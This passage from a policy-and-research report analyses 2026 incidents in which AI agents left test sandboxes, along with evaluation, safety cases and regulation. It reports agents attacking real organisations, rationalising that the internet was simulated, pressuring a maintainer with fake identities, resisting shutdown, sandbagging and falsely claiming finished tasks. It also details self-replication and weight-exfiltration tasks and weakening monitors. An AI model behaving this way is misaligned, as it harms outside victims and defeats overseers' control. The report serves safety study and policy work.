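- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after realising that the company was real.

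Anthropic tried to contact the affected organisations and reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusions. In July, the company concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It thought the models had reasonably believed the real internet was part of the simulation.

In September, Anthropic revised this view. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had also searched about 481 million transcripts without finding others as serious. It now blamed the incidents on two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

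The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Before publishing the package, the model reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic showed other instances of Mythos 5 the evidence it had seen, one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% of it as real.

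Researchers then replayed parts of the run with changes. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention that it might be, but no less likely to carry on. The model abandoned its plan to publish on PyPI only when told unambiguously that it was connected to the real internet, and in 22% of those replays it still looked for a simulated way to publish the package. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action, but only 40% when given three turns earlier.

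Anthropic noted in the July account that its newest model, the research model, was the one that stopped by itself. The replays make this less reassuring. When the researchers replayed that run, the model usually continued its attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

A Claude model worked alone in every run, and Anthropic found no sign that the model pursued a goal beyond its assigned task or tried to hide its actions. The incidents are therefore mixed on the four contrasts between the escape and assembly models. A single agent went outside ordinary operations, as in the escape model, but it had no harmful aim and did not have to break through a barrier. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents.

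### The UK institute's tests

AISI's case involved no escape. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI had given agents internet access during a security test, because a human attacker would have it, and had turned off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

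Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. The runs were not fully independent because, as in OpenAI's case, some became connected through a service outside their test environments. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files for others to use, and later agents found and used them.

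In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but said that several attempts had nearly succeeded. Its staff stopped all the tests within an hour of an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. The alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the tests as they ran.

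Some test instructions contained errors that led agents to believe there was no legitimate solution, a situation that resembles the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. These errors do not explain all of the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had all the information they needed. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real.

### Whether misconfiguration explains the incidents

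Several commentators have blamed the test setups. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that Anthropic's four incidents reflect a problem with the supply of tests, not four separate model failures, because all four involved the same supplier. The software developer Simon Willison found AISI's results "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had combined open internet access with disabled filters.

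| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the testers intend agents to have open internet access? | No | No | Yes |
| How agents reached the internet | Previously unknown software flaws | A connection left open by mistake | A connection provided on purpose |
| Did runs build on each other? | Yes, on a large scale | No | Yes, in some cases |
| Who raised the alarm? | A monitoring tool, after the breach | The company's own review, up to months later | A monitoring tool, after about three days |

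Misconfiguration is a good explanation of how Anthropic's models reached the internet. The company believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, and says it should have reconsidered that choice as models improved.

The explanation fits OpenAI's case much less well. Agents found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, so OpenAI could not have prevented the crossing just by checking its settings against a list of known problems. Babcock and colleagues had warned about such flaws in 2017. OpenAI still made the attack easier by giving many environments the same login, connecting high-risk tests to a shared service, and letting a test continue after the alert in June.

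Knowing how agents got out does not explain what they did next. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 test as a simulation with the same faulty set-up and ran different models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Since the set-up was the same, the difference must come from the models. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time, so the figures may not predict how they would behave on the real internet. The set-up also affects what a given model does. OpenAI has found that its models attack infrastructure far less often inside the harness it uses for its products.

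Supporters of the assembly model would say that misconfiguration fits their account. In Anthropic's tests, the open connection would have done little harm with a more cautious model, and Mythos 5 would have had no real targets without the connection. Anthropic and its supplier each knew part of the set-up, but neither knew that the parts did not match.

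## Testing a model and testing the system built around it

The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all happened during dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model can do things that would make serious harm easier. Such tests are necessary under the escape threat model. Under the assembly threat model, testers also have to examine the system that combines the model with other components, which can take far more forms than the model itself.

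### What a model can do

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares a harmful outcome to a gate that an actor reaches by ladder. The actor starts with some rungs, such as money, expertise or equipment, and AI may add others. A model that explains laboratory work gives little help to a novice without a laboratory and more to a trained team that has one. CSIS therefore wants each test to specify the outcome, the actor, what the actor already has, and the barrier the model would weaken. In the escape threat model, the actor is the agent itself, and it starts with the tools and permissions people have given it.

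Developers use test results to decide when a model needs extra safeguards by setting a capability threshold, the level of ability at which they require them. Shah and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind links each threshold to a score on a set of tasks. The company can then forecast when its models will reach that score and prepare the safeguards in time.

AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) tests for autonomous replication, in which an agent makes working copies of itself that can spread across the internet. The researchers worked backwards from that outcome to four abilities, using a version of fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to split a failure into the events that would produce it.

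| Ability | What the agent must do | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Extract its own weights from a controlled environment | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures |
| Obtaining resources | Get money or computing power | Open an account with a cloud company |
| Replicating | Install itself on new machines | Make copies that can make further copies |
| Persistence | Keep its access and avoid coming back under human control | Set up a system for controlling a network of machines |

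The benchmark has 20 task families. AISI's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of agent benchmarks, also gives 86. All the tasks run in an isolated environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

AISI tested seven models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine families at the hardest difficulty. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 6.7% of them scores 50%, because 1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. The score therefore suits an agent that can fail repeatedly without consequences, but overstates the chances of one whose failures would set off an alarm.

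The models were good at using cloud companies' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at an identity check that required a convincing photograph and document, and they struggled to get past realistic protections on model weights and to set up copies that would keep running.

Scores then rose quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 families. On these, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were still best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at copying themselves and keeping access. A 60% success rate on separate tasks also does not mean a 60% chance of replicating. An agent with a 60% chance at each of the four abilities would get through all four only 13% of the time if the results were independent.

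Those figures end in the third quarter of 2025, so they don't cover current models. Other replication tests are not directly comparable. In *SOCK* (2025), eight models succeeded on 65% of model-task pairs, but that benchmark counts copying to the same machine as replication, as well as the harder task of copying to another machine. In May 2026, Palisade Research reported that agents could break into another machine and start a working copy there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%.

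Palisade's test left out two of the obstacles in RepliBench. The agents copied the weights of Qwen, a model that anyone can download, so they did not have to extract their own from a guarded company. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out that the target machines were also intentionally vulnerable. The result shows that a 2026 model could carry out the copying stage, a weak point a year earlier, against poor defences, but it is little evidence of what the model could do against a well-defended target.

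### What a model tends to do

A propensity test gives the model an opportunity to misbehave and counts how often it does. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* describes one that tested 13 models for resistance to shutdown in more than 100,000 trials. Grok 4 resisted in 97% of its trials, and some models actively sabotaged the shutdown program. SHADE-Arena tests capability instead, since it tells the agent to do a hidden harmful task and measures whether the agent can complete it without a monitor noticing.

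After the summer's incidents, AISI wanted to know whether GPT-6 Astra would also attack outside targets during a security test. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), it had language models simulate the entire environment so that no action could reach a real system. To see what the model would attempt, it turned off the filters that normally block such activity. GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

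A simulation is safe, but a model may notice that it is in one, which can distort the results in either direction. Some models in the RepliBench tests refused to continue once they recognised a simulation, which made them look less capable than they were. In Anthropic's rebuilt version of the Mythos 5 test, its newer models did the reverse, acting harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. A propensity test is therefore more useful for comparing models under the same conditions than for predicting how often they will misbehave in use.

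### From a missing step to a safety argument

If a model lacks an ability that the harm requires, its developer can argue that the model is safe without knowing anything about its aims. This is an inability argument, and it has a simple form:

1. To cause the harm, the model must be able to do A.
2. The model cannot do A.
3. Therefore the model cannot cause the harm.

Developers present such arguments in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The reasoning is valid, but it applies only when a model fails the tests. AISI holds that a model that fails some RepliBench tasks probably cannot replicate by itself, but does not claim that a model that passed them all could.

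The first premise is false if there is a way around the missing step. Models failed the identity check, which would keep them out of ordinary banking, but they could handle cryptocurrency and sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. A human accomplice could also pass the check for them. In a fault tree, a harm that needs several things at once is blocked when any one is missing, but if an agent can get one of those things in several ways, all of those ways must fail to block the harm at that point.

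Evidence for the second premise usually consists of failed attempts. AISI normally runs each task ten times per model. If all ten attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, since a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. More trials narrow the range but do not correct for a poor harness or a model that deliberately underperforms.

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. AISI found that models could do it when told to. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs of unprompted sandbagging and found none, though the search would have missed a model that kept such reasoning out of its written thoughts. A milder problem appeared in the RepliBench runs, where models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without taking any action, or skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious.

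### The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming inside the company. To do so, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how people are using and overseeing it. They ran five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that the model did not meet these requirements.

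Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, using methods from industries such as aviation and carmaking. They had little contact with DeepMind and worked mostly from its published paper.

The reviewers' most important objection is that DeepMind's evaluations tested the language model by itself. The language model is only one of eleven components in the realistic deployment the reviewers describe. The others include memory, an orchestrator, a tool gateway, access controls, monitors and human reviewers.

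The other components could supply part of what the model lacks. A model that cannot work out its situation may find it described in its instructions, and memory lets it add to that knowledge over many sessions. A model that is poor at hiding a harmful plan may work inside an orchestrator that splits jobs into steps that each look harmless. The whole system would then have the ability that DeepMind tested for, but testing the model alone would not reveal it.

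The reviewers also thought the tests were narrower than their number suggests. Nine of the eleven evaluations of situational awareness followed the same basic pattern: the model had to realise that it could not finish its task without changing a settings file. The reviewers considered the results moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly at the abilities tested, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

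They also disputed the first premise, citing two cases in which a single change passed through ordinary controls and caused severe harm without stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

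These examples are less decisive than the reviewers suggest. Both were accidents, which require no stealth, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike case shows how much damage one accepted change can do, and a model with the right access would need to deceive its own reviewers only once. This casts doubt on the claim that only stealth at the level of top humans would be dangerous.

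The review does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme. Barrett and colleagues identified a gap in the argument concerning memory and orchestration, but they did not measure its size because they built no combined system and ran no tests. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make decisions or had published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. They praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning more openly than most developers do, which made the review possible.

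### Testing the deployed system

The obvious remedy is to test the model inside the system that people will use. Suppose the office wants to know whether its assistant is vulnerable to invoice fraud. A test of the model could measure how often it obeys an instruction hidden in a document. A system test would send the false invoice through the real email connection to an isolated copy of the office's systems, then keep that copy running until the assistant paid the supplier's next genuine bill, perhaps a week later. Barrett and colleagues similarly criticise DeepMind's tests because most covered a single session and so could not detect knowledge that builds up over several sessions.

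The harness also affects how much ability a test reveals. AISI found that the best outside harnesses reliably beat simple ones on software tasks, with the largest gap in late 2024. A laboratory that tests only with a simple harness may underestimate what its customers will build. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts system evaluations first among its risk assessment topics.

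Groups of agents need their own tests. Barrett and colleagues warned that many copies of a model, each with modest access, might together have nearly as much control of a network as an administrator, and could coordinate if they found a way to communicate. Their paper is dated 27 April 2026, eleven days before an agent at OpenAI left the first stray file in Artifactory.

A developer could test for this danger with the design that Park and colleagues used to study useful teamwork. The developer would run the same number of agents with the same budgets, once in isolation and once with a shared place to write, and compare how often they crossed a boundary. The difference would estimate the effect of the connection. But the developer has to guess which connections agents will find. OpenAI's agents did not use the collaboration tool the company had built for them, so a group test that provided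 only that tool would have missed the message board.

No test before release can cover every use, so under the assembly model, developers also need to monitor systems after release. They commonly have one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning and block anything dangerous. This safeguard may be weakening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are declining in new models. Developers cannot assume that monitoring will catch problems that were impractical to test for.

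### The number of combinations

The 651 agent add-ons that passed SkillReact's individual checks show how quickly the work grows. The number of pairs is

651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575

and the number of triples is

651 × 650 × 649 / 6 = 45,770,725

If each test took one minute and ran on one machine, testing all the pairs would take about five months, and all the triples about 87 years. There would be 7.4 billion groups of four. Adding a 652nd add-on would create another 651 pairs and 211,575 triples to test.

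Registries mostly check add-ons one at a time. According to *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, ClawHub labels each add-on as clean or suspicious and rejects malicious ones. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) formally describes what such checks miss by comparing the arrangements of capabilities that each add-on allows alone with those possible when an agent has both. Suppose two add-ons have two capabilities each, all different, and order matters because reading a file and then sending a message differs from doing the reverse. Each add-on alone allows four sequences without repetition. Together they allow 64, so 56 cannot occur with either add-on alone. Checking add-ons one at a time misses all 56, though most will be harmless.

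Wang and colleagues argue that the right thing to check is the set of add-ons one agent has installed, not the whole registry. This leaves fewer combinations to test. An agent with ten add-ons has 45 pairs and 120 triples.

A check at installation can be even faster if it looks for known dangerous combinations of capabilities. SkillReact records eight capabilities, so there are at most 2⁸ = 256 different capability profiles, however many add-ons a registry holds. When a user installs an add-on, a program can pool the capabilities of everything installed and compare them with each of the ten forbidden combinations. This will find a forbidden combination whether the capabilities come from two add-ons or five.

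This speed brings false alarms, which made up most of SkillReact's hits. Users who see mostly mistaken warnings may start to ignore them. The check also misses any combination not on the list.

When the rules for combining capabilities are more complicated, a program can recalculate the closure after every change. Spera's original method had to repeat the full safety calculation each time. He writes that his follow-up paper makes it possible to update only the results a change affects, as a database can. This matters for a company that changes permissions every day.

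Isolation reduces the number of possible combinations. Twenty add-ons in a single session form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If the company divides them among four isolated agents with five each, only 40 pairs and 40 triples remain. This reduction holds only if the agents are actually isolated, and a shared storage service like Artifactory would break that isolation.

Testers can also start from the harm, as AISI did with RepliBench. To learn how money could leave, the office can list the ways to make a payment and the ways to change where a payment goes, then examine only the permissions involved instead of testing every combination. This is efficient for harms that somebody has thought of. For other harms, OpenAI now recommends that organisations continuously use AI agents to attack their own systems, because several changes that seemed unrelated when people made them can together create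 security gaps.

### When the harness lowers the risk

The components around a model can also make it safer. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. With the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) from OpenAI's products, this rate could be more than 100 times lower than with the lighter, generic prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

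OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. Its report attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness of Codex, its coding product, in another. The phrase "could fall" may also describe the best result rather than a typical one. Because OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, the comparison does not show which mattered more.

Even a reduction of this size may not be enough when many agents are running. If it cut each run's chance of attacking infrastructure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a company that launched 20,000 runs would still expect about two attacks, down from 200.

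OpenAI also offers a mode in Codex that asks another model to review risky actions before the agent takes them. The company tested this reviewer on some of the records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. Adding a component like this lowers risk differently from a prompt, because it can stop an action that the agent has already chosen.

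A test of the bare model can therefore overstate the danger of a finished product as well as understate it. Developers have reason to test both the system, to see what is likely to happen with the safeguards in place, and the bare model, to see what could happen without them. Models may realistically be used without safeguards, since OpenAI's researchers were running the models without the production safeguards when the attack began, and a thief who stole the weights would not install them.

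### When to test again

A safety argument about a system can go out of date even if no single change to the system looks important. DeepMind expected its safety argument about scheming to cover the tested models' immediate successors for about four months. Barrett and colleagues object that this limit was informal and not tied to anything measurable. Developers often update a model between major releases, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. DeepMind was also working to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe, because models that can plan and understand their own situation are more useful as products.

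A developer can miss gradual change if it decides when to retest a model by comparing each version only with the previous one. Suppose it repeats its full tests whenever an update raises the model's score on dangerous tasks by at least 10 percentage points. The score starts at 30%, and each of twelve monthly updates adds two points. After a year the score is 54%, but no update has triggered a retest. If the developer instead compares each version with the last one it fully tested, the fifth update triggers a full retest.

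Adding up changes in this way does not account for how they combine. None of the office assistant's three permissions would have scored high for risk, and their total might not have either. Only a check of what the permissions allow together would have revealed the theft.

| Trigger for a new test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time: a set period has passed | Slow drift, and changes that nobody recorded | Anything dangerous that happens between two tests |
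| Permissions: somebody adds a tool, widens access or connects agents | New routes to harm, as soon as they open | A better model or a fuller memory behind the same permissions, and channels that agents improvise |
| Measured capability: a score passes a threshold or rises by a set amount | A model that can do more than the tested one | New access that leaves the score unchanged, and abilities that the tests fail to bring out |

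A timed trigger is simple, and no one can avoid it by describing a change as minor, but events can move faster than its schedule. If software ability doubles every 4.2 months, as METR's figures suggest, a model could nearly double its time horizon within the four months DeepMind allowed. OpenAI's agents went from their first note in Artifactory to the open internet in 14 days. A test on a random date in a four-month cycle would have had about an 11% chance of falling within those 14 days.

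Permission triggers are precise and easy to run, because administrators already record many of these changes and a program can check them immediately. They would have caught the invoice fraud when the company added payments, but not the message board, since the agents' shared login already let them read and write files.

Capability triggers suit the escape threat model best. A developer that had tracked unauthorised communication during training might have noticed in May that OpenAI's research model was becoming more dangerous, as the company's later review of the records found. But a developer has to run a test to learn whether the trigger applies, and testing after every small update is expensive. CSIS recommends reassessment after material changes in model performance. Read literally, that would not cover an administrator giving an unchanged model access to the bank.

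Because the tests differ in cost, a company could combine them by running the automatic check of dangerous combinations at every change in permissions and a short set of capability tests at every model update. It could run the full system test on a fixed schedule, or when enough changes had accumulated since the last one. Barrett and colleagues likewise want safety cases to list the events that require a new assessment, including model updates, wider deployment and new information about threats. They do not measure how well such triggers work, so companies would still have to use judgement to set the intervals and thresholds.

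Any such scheme also needs someone who can see all the changes. If the developer updates the model behind the office assistant on Tuesday and an office administrator raises the assistant's payment limit on Wednesday, each sees only one small change to a system that has already passed its tests.

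## Rules for models and rules for the connections between them

Most rules that developers and lawmakers have written for advanced AI apply to models and the companies that train them. A developer that updates its model has probably published a safety policy and, in California and the European Union, also has legal duties. Rules about permissions, connections and use come mostly from computer security and product law, and they vary much more from one organisation to the next. An office administrator who raises an AI assistant's payment limit may have only a company handbook to follow.

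### Safety frameworks and a shelved release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. A model that could open entirely new routes is "Critical" and needs safeguards during development.

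Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In September 2025 it added one for harmful manipulation. It also extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments, because a model that speeds up AI research can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to hold back any model whose safeguards had fallen behind its capabilities. It dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026 and now relies more on regular risk reports, such as the one on Mythos Preview.

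Such thresholds suit the escape threat model because they describe what one model can do. Their weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds, decides whether a model has reached them, and can rewrite the policy.

A company can still enforce its own rules, even when that means shelving a planned release. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

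This was a release gate, a point where a developer must decide whether a model is safe enough to offer to the public. OpenAI based its decision on what the model tended to do, while the published thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. But a release gate has no effect on a model that stays inside the company. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

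### Laws that count training compute

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which models to regulate. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Providers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, which mostly concern documentation and copyright.

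California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Lawmakers had tried to regulate the largest models in 2024 with SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*. SB 53 relies more on disclosure than SB 1047 did. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, so the law covers some models before release.

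A compute threshold is easy to apply, and a developer can tell in advance whether a planned model will cross it. But the compute count leaves out what people attach to the model afterwards. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the European threshold, and then teaches it to use tools. If the tools bring a compute-equivalent gain of 20 on some tasks, as they did for Toolformer, the model handles those tasks as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations. If learning to use the tools adds 0.1% to the training compute, the official count rises only to 5.005 × 10²⁴.

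The companies that connect models to other systems mostly fall outside these duties too. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute, and connecting a model to a bank account uses no training compute.

The AI Act does take connections into account in one way. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and its criteria include the tools the model has access to. This helps more when a developer supplies the tools than when thousands of customers add their own, because the Commission would still be classifying the model and not any customer's system.

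SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deceiving the developer to get around controls also counts if a model does so outside a test designed to provoke such deception and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody and mainly tried to deceive an automated scorer, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether their escape, the largest known, would be reportable.

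### Permissions, identities, logs and liability

Rules on connections govern what an agent can reach. The oldest is least privilege, the principle that a program or person should have only the access a task requires. If the company takes away the office assistant's right to edit bank details, the invoice fraud becomes impossible whichever model the assistant uses, but a person then has to enter each supplier's new details by hand.

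A company that wants to limit an agent also has to know which agent did what. This was difficult with OpenAI's shared login for Artifactory, because many agents appeared to the service as the same user. With separate identities, a company could revoke one agent's access without stopping the rest, and its logs could connect each action to an agent and each agent to a person. Logs alone prevent little; for example, OpenAI's staff saw agents exchanging messages in June and let the test continue.

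An industry comment published by SecurityBrief UK turns these principles into four questions to settle before deployment: what the agent may touch, what is out of bounds, who gets an alert when it nears a boundary, and who is responsible if it crosses one. The office assistant might be allowed to touch the accounts mailbox and unpaid bills, but not the supplier file. The finance manager might get the alerts, and the head of accounts might be responsible if it crosses a boundary. Most of this takes an afternoon to write down, but keeping the answers correct as the company adds tools is harder.

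Liability gives companies a financial reason to do that work. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software and AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the foreseeable effects of connecting it to other products. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. These rules are close to what is needed under the assembly threat model. But only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to private property or lost personal data. The office could not use the directive to recover its €5,000. Whether it could recover the money another way would depend on its contracts and on national law.

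Incident reporting rules can cover the connections between models when harm, rather than model size, triggers the duty to report. The Institute for Law & AI discussed the summer's containment failures with CSIS at an event on 24 August (LawAI, 2026). Mackenzie Arnold, the institute's managing director of US policy, said that voluntary reports from companies had proven insufficient. She called for mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how companies use models internally. Anthropic's case supports her call for more visibility, since the victims might never have learned of the intrusions without the company's own search.

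### A risk register for agent systems

Organisations that use agents need a method for finding their own risks, and most cannot do a full security analysis of every system. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, offer a simpler procedure, the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. Two of them work for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. They divide a system into three kinds of element:

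- **Components** are the parts of a single agent: the model, its tools, its instructions and its memory.
- **Design** covers how agents are joined, what each may access, and how people monitor them.
- **Capabilities** are the actions the system can take by itself, such as running code, making payments or sending official messages.

The framework focuses on capabilities because tools change too quickly to regulate one by one. Several search products give an agent the same capability, while a single connection to a code repository may give it many. A rule about payments still applies when a company switches payment tools. Khoo and colleagues also think people without technical training find it easier to reason about actions than about software.

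The organisation then builds a risk register, in which each entry links an element to a failure mode and a hazard. The agent may fail by itself, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool may malfunction. For example, a malicious website could manipulate an agent through its internet access and cause a security breach. Every entry has recommended controls at three levels of importance, and the organisation must adopt the most basic ones. Khoo and colleagues expect considerable risk to remain even then.

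This procedure would lead the office to ask useful questions about email, files and payments. It might still miss the invoice fraud, because each entry starts from one element and the fraud needs three capabilities together. Khoo and colleagues treat systems with more capabilities as riskier. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the office cannot tell from a count whether three capabilities are harmless or make theft possible. It could fix this by adding a column for the other capabilities each risk requires, which would turn the register into a simple list of Spera's rules.

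Khoo and colleagues also suggest keeping only the risks that academic research or industry cases support. This keeps the risk register short, but it favours dangers that have already happened. A company that followed this advice in April 2026 would probably not have listed the risk of isolated agents using a software package store as a message board.

### Four layers around a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues aim their proposals at networks in which agents from many owners trade with each other, where they think patchwork AGI could form. They propose four layers of protection, so that one can fail without leaving the network defenceless:

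1. **Market design.** Agents deal with each other inside a sandbox economy, cut off wholly or partly from the ordinary one. They have verifiable identities and reputations, and operators can halt trading when activity becomes abnormal, as stock exchanges do.
2. **Baseline agent safety.** Each agent must meet minimum standards before it joins. It has to resist manipulation, for example, and stop when people tell it to.
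3. **Monitoring.** Overseers watch the whole network for spreading failures and for tightly connected groups of agents whose joint abilities are growing. They keep records that investigators can use.
4. **Regulation.** Law and institutions outside the market settle who is liable for harm that several agents cause together, and set standards for everyone.

Baseline safety applies to each agent individually, so it would be familiar to someone who defends the escape threat model. The other layers apply to interactions between agents or to the network as a whole.

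Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that insulating a market makes it less useful. In a sealed market, the office assistant could agree a price with a supplier's agent, but it could not pay. A person would have to enter each payment, which would take about 33 hours for 1,000 invoices at two minutes each. The company could instead let payments below €500 through automatically, which would save most of that time but would also let a thief steal €5,000 in eleven smaller payments.

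Nobody has tested the four layers together. The attack on Hugging Face raises a further doubt, because the agents met in a place that no one had designed as a market. Rules on reputation and trading would not have applied there. Monitoring might have applied if the overseers had watched traffic between all the agents, not only the official channels. The proposal therefore depends on keeping agents inside the market, which is a containment problem.

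### Europe's inquiry and the research exemption

The 2026 escapes were the AI Act's first serious test. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were already in talks with both companies on 31 July, two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The EU was also expanding its AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, according to Fortune (2026).

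Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. This question closely matches the escape threat model, while monitoring use is closer to the assembly model.

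Drawing on reporting by Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The main legal obstacle is an exemption for research, testing and development on models that a company has not yet placed on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawmakers did not specify what happens if a test meant to stay in a laboratory accidentally reaches the real world.

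MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, collected several answers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a research and advocacy group, argued that nobody should read the Act as creating "a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. He reads the exemption as covering only work inside the laboratory. A company could reply that it planned no real-world test and took steps to prevent one.

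The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, in which case the exemption would not apply. It intends to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this does not give companies legal certainty. If the exemption turns out to cover escaped agents, he wants lawmakers to update the Act.

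Stanciuc describes a narrower argument from people familiar with the inquiry, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. The answer may also differ between the two models in the OpenAI attack, because the company sells GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model. A law based on market placement could therefore apply different rules to two agents that broke into the same server together, which would be odd.

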